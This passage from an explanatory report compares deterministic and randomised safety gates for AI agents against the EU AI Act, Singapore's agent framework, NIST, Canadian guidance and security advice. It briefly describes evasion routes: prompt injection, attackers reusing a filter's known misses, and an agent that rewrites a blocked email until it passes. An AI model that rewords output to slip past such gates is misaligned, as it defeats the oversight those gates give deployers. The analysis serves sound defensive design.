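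Rotating only the key leaves the auditor with much less work. If the key determines which of ten fixed classifiers is used, the auditor can test those ten once. After that, the operator only has to archive one new key each week, and can commit to it in advance, as with a random seed. But a message that gets past all ten classifiers will get through no matter which key is in use.

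## Why do regulators and deployers favour predictable gates?

An operator who randomises a filter, or replaces it every week, may have to defend that choice to a regulator. The EU's AI Act and Singapore's guidance on agents both call for records, human oversight and reliable performance, but neither requires a filter to give identical verdicts on identical inputs. The preference for deterministic gates comes mainly from security advice and from the needs of people who have to write rules, explain them and answer for the results.

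### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's rules on logs, oversight and accuracy cover only "high-risk" systems. National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the high-risk uses. An agent that assesses loan applicants would come under these rules, but one that refunds shop purchases probably wouldn't.

The rules were due to apply to such uses from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them. The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of legislation, sets new dates of 2 December 2027 for these uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

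The first of the three relevant articles, the European Commission's *Article 12*, requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically, with a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose". The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. The article sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera with a database. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

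These fields aren't enough for a replay because they omit the system's version and cover only inputs that produced a match. If the system fails to recognise a wanted person, the minimum log need not contain the picture, so an auditor might have nothing to rerun. Providers can record more, but the appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record.

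The European Commission's *Article 14* requires human oversight of high-risk systems by people who can understand their limits, reverse their output and stop them. The overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. Two people normally have to confirm a remote biometric match separately before anyone acts on it. These duties can make the whole process less repeatable, because two reviewers may disagree about the same case. An auditor can replay a deterministic gate's decision to send a loan to review, but not the reviewer's decision to approve it.

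The Act comes closest to requiring determinism in the European Commission's *Article 15*. High-risk systems must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". This wording concerns levels of performance, not single verdicts. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) point out that the Act doesn't define consistent performance or specify how to measure it. They suggest the term could mean that a measure such as accuracy varies little over time, and add that some variation is unavoidable.

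On that reading, a randomised filter could be more consistent than a deterministic one. Suppose one filter of each kind misses 1% of harmful messages in January. The deterministic filter always misses the same messages. In February, attackers share one of them until it makes up 30% of harmful traffic, and the filter's miss rate rises to about 31%. If the randomised filter has a 1% chance of missing any harmful message, its miss rate stays near 1% whatever the attackers send. With 10,000 harmful messages a month, the rate would usually fall between 0.8% and 1.2%. Attackers could still get a message through by resending it.

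Article 15 also requires, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect, respond to and resolve attacks that use inputs designed to fool a model. Nolte and colleagues don't think the law expects complete protection, because nobody can anticipate every attack and attackers keep adapting. They argue that each component of a system needs its own assessment, including mechanisms that process a model's inputs and outputs. On this view, an assessor would have to examine a high-risk agent's gate even if it contained only hand-written rules.

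### Singapore, the United States and Canada

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published guidance specifically for agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, in January 2026. It updated the framework on 20 May with industry feedback and case studies, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

The January version recommends giving an agent only the tools and data it needs. It also recommends that agents follow a standard operating procedure for routine processes instead of planning their own steps, because organisations already use such procedures to "improve consistency and reduce unpredictability". It says people should approve high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as payments and permanent deletions, and organisations should test before deployment whether the agent follows policy.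 These measures make an agent more predictable, but a gate could comply with all of them and still select low-value payments for review at random.

IMDA also notes that access systems usually set permissions in advance, but in complex work the right permissions may depend on the context, the risk and the current task. An agent may act for several people with different permissions, or create other agents and delegate work to them. A rule such as "this agent may read customer files" doesn't determine whether the agent may read a particular file for a particular employee.

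IMDA warns that human approval has limits too, because reviewers suffer from alert fatigue and automation bias, and continuous human oversight of every agent becomes impractical at scale. It recommends auditing the approvals and adding automated monitoring, which can include agents that monitor other agents. The framework therefore recommends both fixed procedures and AI monitors.

In the United States, NIST started a programme in February to develop technical standards and guidance for agents, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury says its subjects include agents' identity and permissions, their interaction with other systems, and methods of testing them. Pillsbury thinks the resulting guidance may influence procurement requirements. A standard for permissions would suit deterministic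 gates, since whether an agent may open a file needs a definite answer. A testing standard could instead set a maximum miss rate, which a randomised filter could also meet.

Friesen (2026), in *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how*, reported in July that banks and insurers had less than a year to prove how their AI makes decisions. The deadline comes from Guideline E-23, which covers model risk, the risk of harm from a model that is wrong or misused. Identical verdicts wouldn't be enough, because a bank could rerun a rejected loan application, get the same rejection every time and still be unable to explain it. The bank also wouldn't have to remove chance from its models to explain them. Banks have long used random simulations to estimate risk, and they can document these, test them and rerun them with a recorded seed.

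### Vendors who sell determinism as compliance

Some software companies suggest that determinism helps customers comply with the AI Act. SupraWall's *Article 12* advertises "Deterministic Audit Logs" that record every tool interaction and policy decision, and promises that they meet the Act's Article 12 standards "out-of-the-box". TensorTrail's *EU AI Act Article 12* describes a product that links each output to "deterministic trace steps".

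Article 12 requires a record of relevant events but doesn't mention determinism, so an accurate log of a randomised filter's verdicts could meet the requirement as well as a log of a fixed-rule filter's verdicts. The promise of compliance "out-of-the-box" is also doubtful, because how much traceability is needed depends on what the customer's system is for. Someone has to decide which events matter in that system before anyone can check whether the product records them.

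The products may still be useful. SupraWall's logs would cover inputs, outputs and policy decisions, which is more than Article 12's minimum for biometric systems. TensorTrail adds hash chains and signatures, which the article doesn't require but help an auditor trust the records. A customer could get these benefits with a randomised filter too, because they come from complete and secure logging.

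### Why security advisers prefer fixed limits

Security guidance recommends deterministic gates much more explicitly. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre compares an agent to a "confused deputy", a program tricked into using its special privileges on someone else's behalf. He regards language models as inherently confusable, so a designer should assume that an attacker can make the agent use any of its tools. The worst outcome then depends on what those tools can do, so a fixed limit on the tools also limits the harm.

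One rule he describes lowers an agent's privileges to those of whoever wrote the material it is reading. An agent that reads email from strangers would then have no access to privileged tools. A gate can enforce this rule by checking who sent the email, without judging whether the email is malicious. But the rule would also block harmless work that depends on outside material, much as Yu et al.'s gate stopped an agent from opening links that colleagues had posted.

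David C expects some risk to remain even with fixed limits, and suggests that a system that can't tolerate it may be a bad use for a language model. He also reports that Microsoft found ways of marking outside text as data that make prompt injection harder. These methods depend on the model learning to respect the marks, so they can't enforce a boundary. He tells buyers to be suspicious of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

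Díaz and colleagues describe Google's approach, which combines fixed rules with learned judgement. Their purchase gate allows any purchase under $100 without confirmation, even if it came from a hidden instruction. Google's guard models may catch some of these attacks, but Díaz and colleagues don't regard the models' verdicts as guarantees. When the models miss an attack, the gate still keeps each unconfirmed purchase under $100.

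Companies use written rules for some jobs and learned classifiers for others. AWS sells a gate that checks agents' tool calls against written policies, while Anthropic and OpenAI use learned classifiers to screen messages to their chatbots. Rules suit decisions such as who may issue refunds, which a policy can list in a way it can't list every request for dangerous instructions. The UK government's advice also varies by job. The National Cyber Security Centre recommends fixed limits on agents' actions, while the AI Security Institute, having broken two companies' classifiers, recommended adding monitoring across many requests.

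### Knowing the rules in advance

People can plan around fixed rules, which is one reason to prefer them. If a shop's refund limit is $500, a manager knows that the agent can refund $450 and that a $600 refund must be handled another way. Even if the manager knew the odds used by a randomised gate, they wouldn't know whether a particular refund would go through. An honest user who gets an unexplained refusal may waste time rewording a request that was acceptable from the start.

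Attackers can also plan around the rules. A fraudster who wants $900 could ask for two refunds of $450. The shop can prevent this by applying the limit to each customer's total refunds for the week, and it can publish that rule too. The case for advance notice is strongest for structural rules like this one, which an attacker can't follow without doing less harm.

Rules can also become known through compliance documents. Article 15 requires providers to declare a high-risk system's accuracy in its instructions for use. The amended text on EUR-Lex requires more disclosure when one company turns another's AI system into its own high-risk product. The original provider must share technical documentation, describe "known limitations and failure modes", and give access for testing. This duty doesn't apply if the original provider had clearly ruled out such a conversion.

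This helps the second company avoid deploying a filter with flaws that the first already knows about. But it also gives more people access to a list of the filter's misses, even though the law doesn't require the companies to publish it. Anyone who obtains the list can use those misses until someone repairs them, though each might take several attempts if the filter is randomised. The companies can reduce this risk by signing confidentiality agreements and by repairing the listed misses before sharing the document.

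### Equal treatment and appeals

Predictable gates also appeal to anyone who has to justify decisions about people. Two customers who make the same request on the same facts can reasonably expect the same answer, and a deterministic filter gives it to them. A customer whose payment was blocked will find it hard to accept that an identical payment went through a minute later. Random selection can be fair in another sense, as with airport searches, where every passenger may face the same odds.

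Determinism guarantees equal treatment only for identical requests, and real requests are rarely identical. Two patients might ask a chatbot the same question about a medicine in different words, and a deterministic classifier could block one and allow the other. Each patient would get the same result on a second try, but the difference between them would still be unfair. A structural rule treats people more equally because it ignores wording. If a gate checks only the price and date of an order, every customer with the same price and date gets the same answer.

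Structural rules are also easier to contest. If an airline's gate refuses a cancellation because the booking record wrongly shows that the customer has flown one leg, the customer can offer evidence, the airline can correct the record, and the gate will allow the cancellation. With a learned classifier, the customer may have no fact to dispute, and running the message again will produce the same refusal. The customer then needs someone who can overrule the classifier. Article 14 requires high-risk systems to let a person overrule them, but that person is whoever the deployer has assigned to oversee the system.

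Appeals tend to correct only wrongful blocks, because a fraudster whose payment goes through has no reason to complain. If an operator revises its rules only in response to complaints, the gate will gradually become more permissive. To find actions that the gate wrongly allowed, the operator also has to check a sample of allowed actions, preferably a random one, even if the gate itself is deterministic.

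### Deciding who is responsible

When a written rule allows a harmful payment, investigators can ask who wrote the rule, who approved it and who was responsible for updating it. IMDA observes that accountability is harder when an agent's actions emerge from its interactions "instead of fixed logic". In its framework's example of how a company might divide the work, senior leaders decide what agents may be used for, product teams build and test them, and cybersecurity teams set the basic security measures. A fixed gate fits this arrangement because each rule can have a named owner.

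If a randomised filter allows a certain kind of payment 30% of the time, someone chose that percentage and can be asked to justify it. The choice may look worse in hindsight, because the company knowingly accepted a chance of harm in each case. A company with a deterministic filter also accepts some misses, but it may not know which ones, so it can more easily describe each as an unforeseen error. This makes the deterministic filter easier to defend, but doesn't show that it is safer.

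Assigning blame also requires more than the gate's verdict. Nian and colleagues describe a case where one agent delegates a task to a second, which uses another company's software to fetch sensitive data. If the log records only the second agent's request, investigators can't see who started the task or how the second agent chose that software. They could then blame the wrong party even if they can reproduce the gate's verdict.

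Nian and colleagues also imagine an agent that tries to send an email, is blocked, rewrites it and then gets a person's approval. A log that shows only the final email would omit the earlier refusal. An auditor couldn't tell whether the agent had fixed a problem or found wording that got around the rule. The person who approved the email might not have known about the refusal either.

That person may get the blame even if the company gave them too little time to read the request. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act focuses on providers and doesn't deal adequately with design and context as causes of over-reliance. A provider can warn reviewers not to trust the system too much, but the deployer decides how many requests they have to review each day.

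### Approving one version before use

Regulators often have to approve a product before it can be sold, which is simplest if the product then stays the same. An assessor who has tested a fixed filter knows that the deployed copy will produce the same results on the same test inputs. If the operator changes the filter every week, the assessor has to test each version or approve the process for making the changes.

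The AI Act allows for the second option. *Article 12* on artificialintelligenceact.eu defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. A provider could therefore describe its retraining schedule in that assessment, along with the tests each new version must pass. Changing a secret key should be even easier to plan for, because the rules and classifiers stay the same. Article 15 also provides for systems that continue to learn after release.

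Deployers have a stronger reason to leave older systems unchanged. The amended law on EUR-Lex generally exempts high-risk systems already in use before the new dates, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. Suppose a bank starts using a loan agent in November 2027 and discovers in 2029 that attackers can evade its gate. Correcting one rule probably wouldn't count as a significant design change. Replacing the whole gate might, and that would bring the agent under the Act, so the bank would have a reason to keep patching a weak gate even though a new one would be safer.

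Approval also encourages companies to focus on passing the test. Under the AI Act, a provider that follows officially recognised technical standards is presumed to comply with the requirements they cover. Nolte and colleagues note that Article 15 leaves the choice of accuracy measure to the provider, and that a model may look more robust under some measures than others. They want standards and official guidelines to explain how providers should choose.

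The choice of test cases also matters. The measured violation rate of Yu and colleagues' retail gate roughly doubled once their test included two policy clauses they had overlooked. A company under pressure to pass might leave such clauses out. If the test cases are fixed, it could also add a rule to its deterministic filter for each case the filter fails, until the filter passes every time without being much better at stopping new attacks. Assessors can make this harder by testing a fixed version of the filter on secret cases that they replace regularly.
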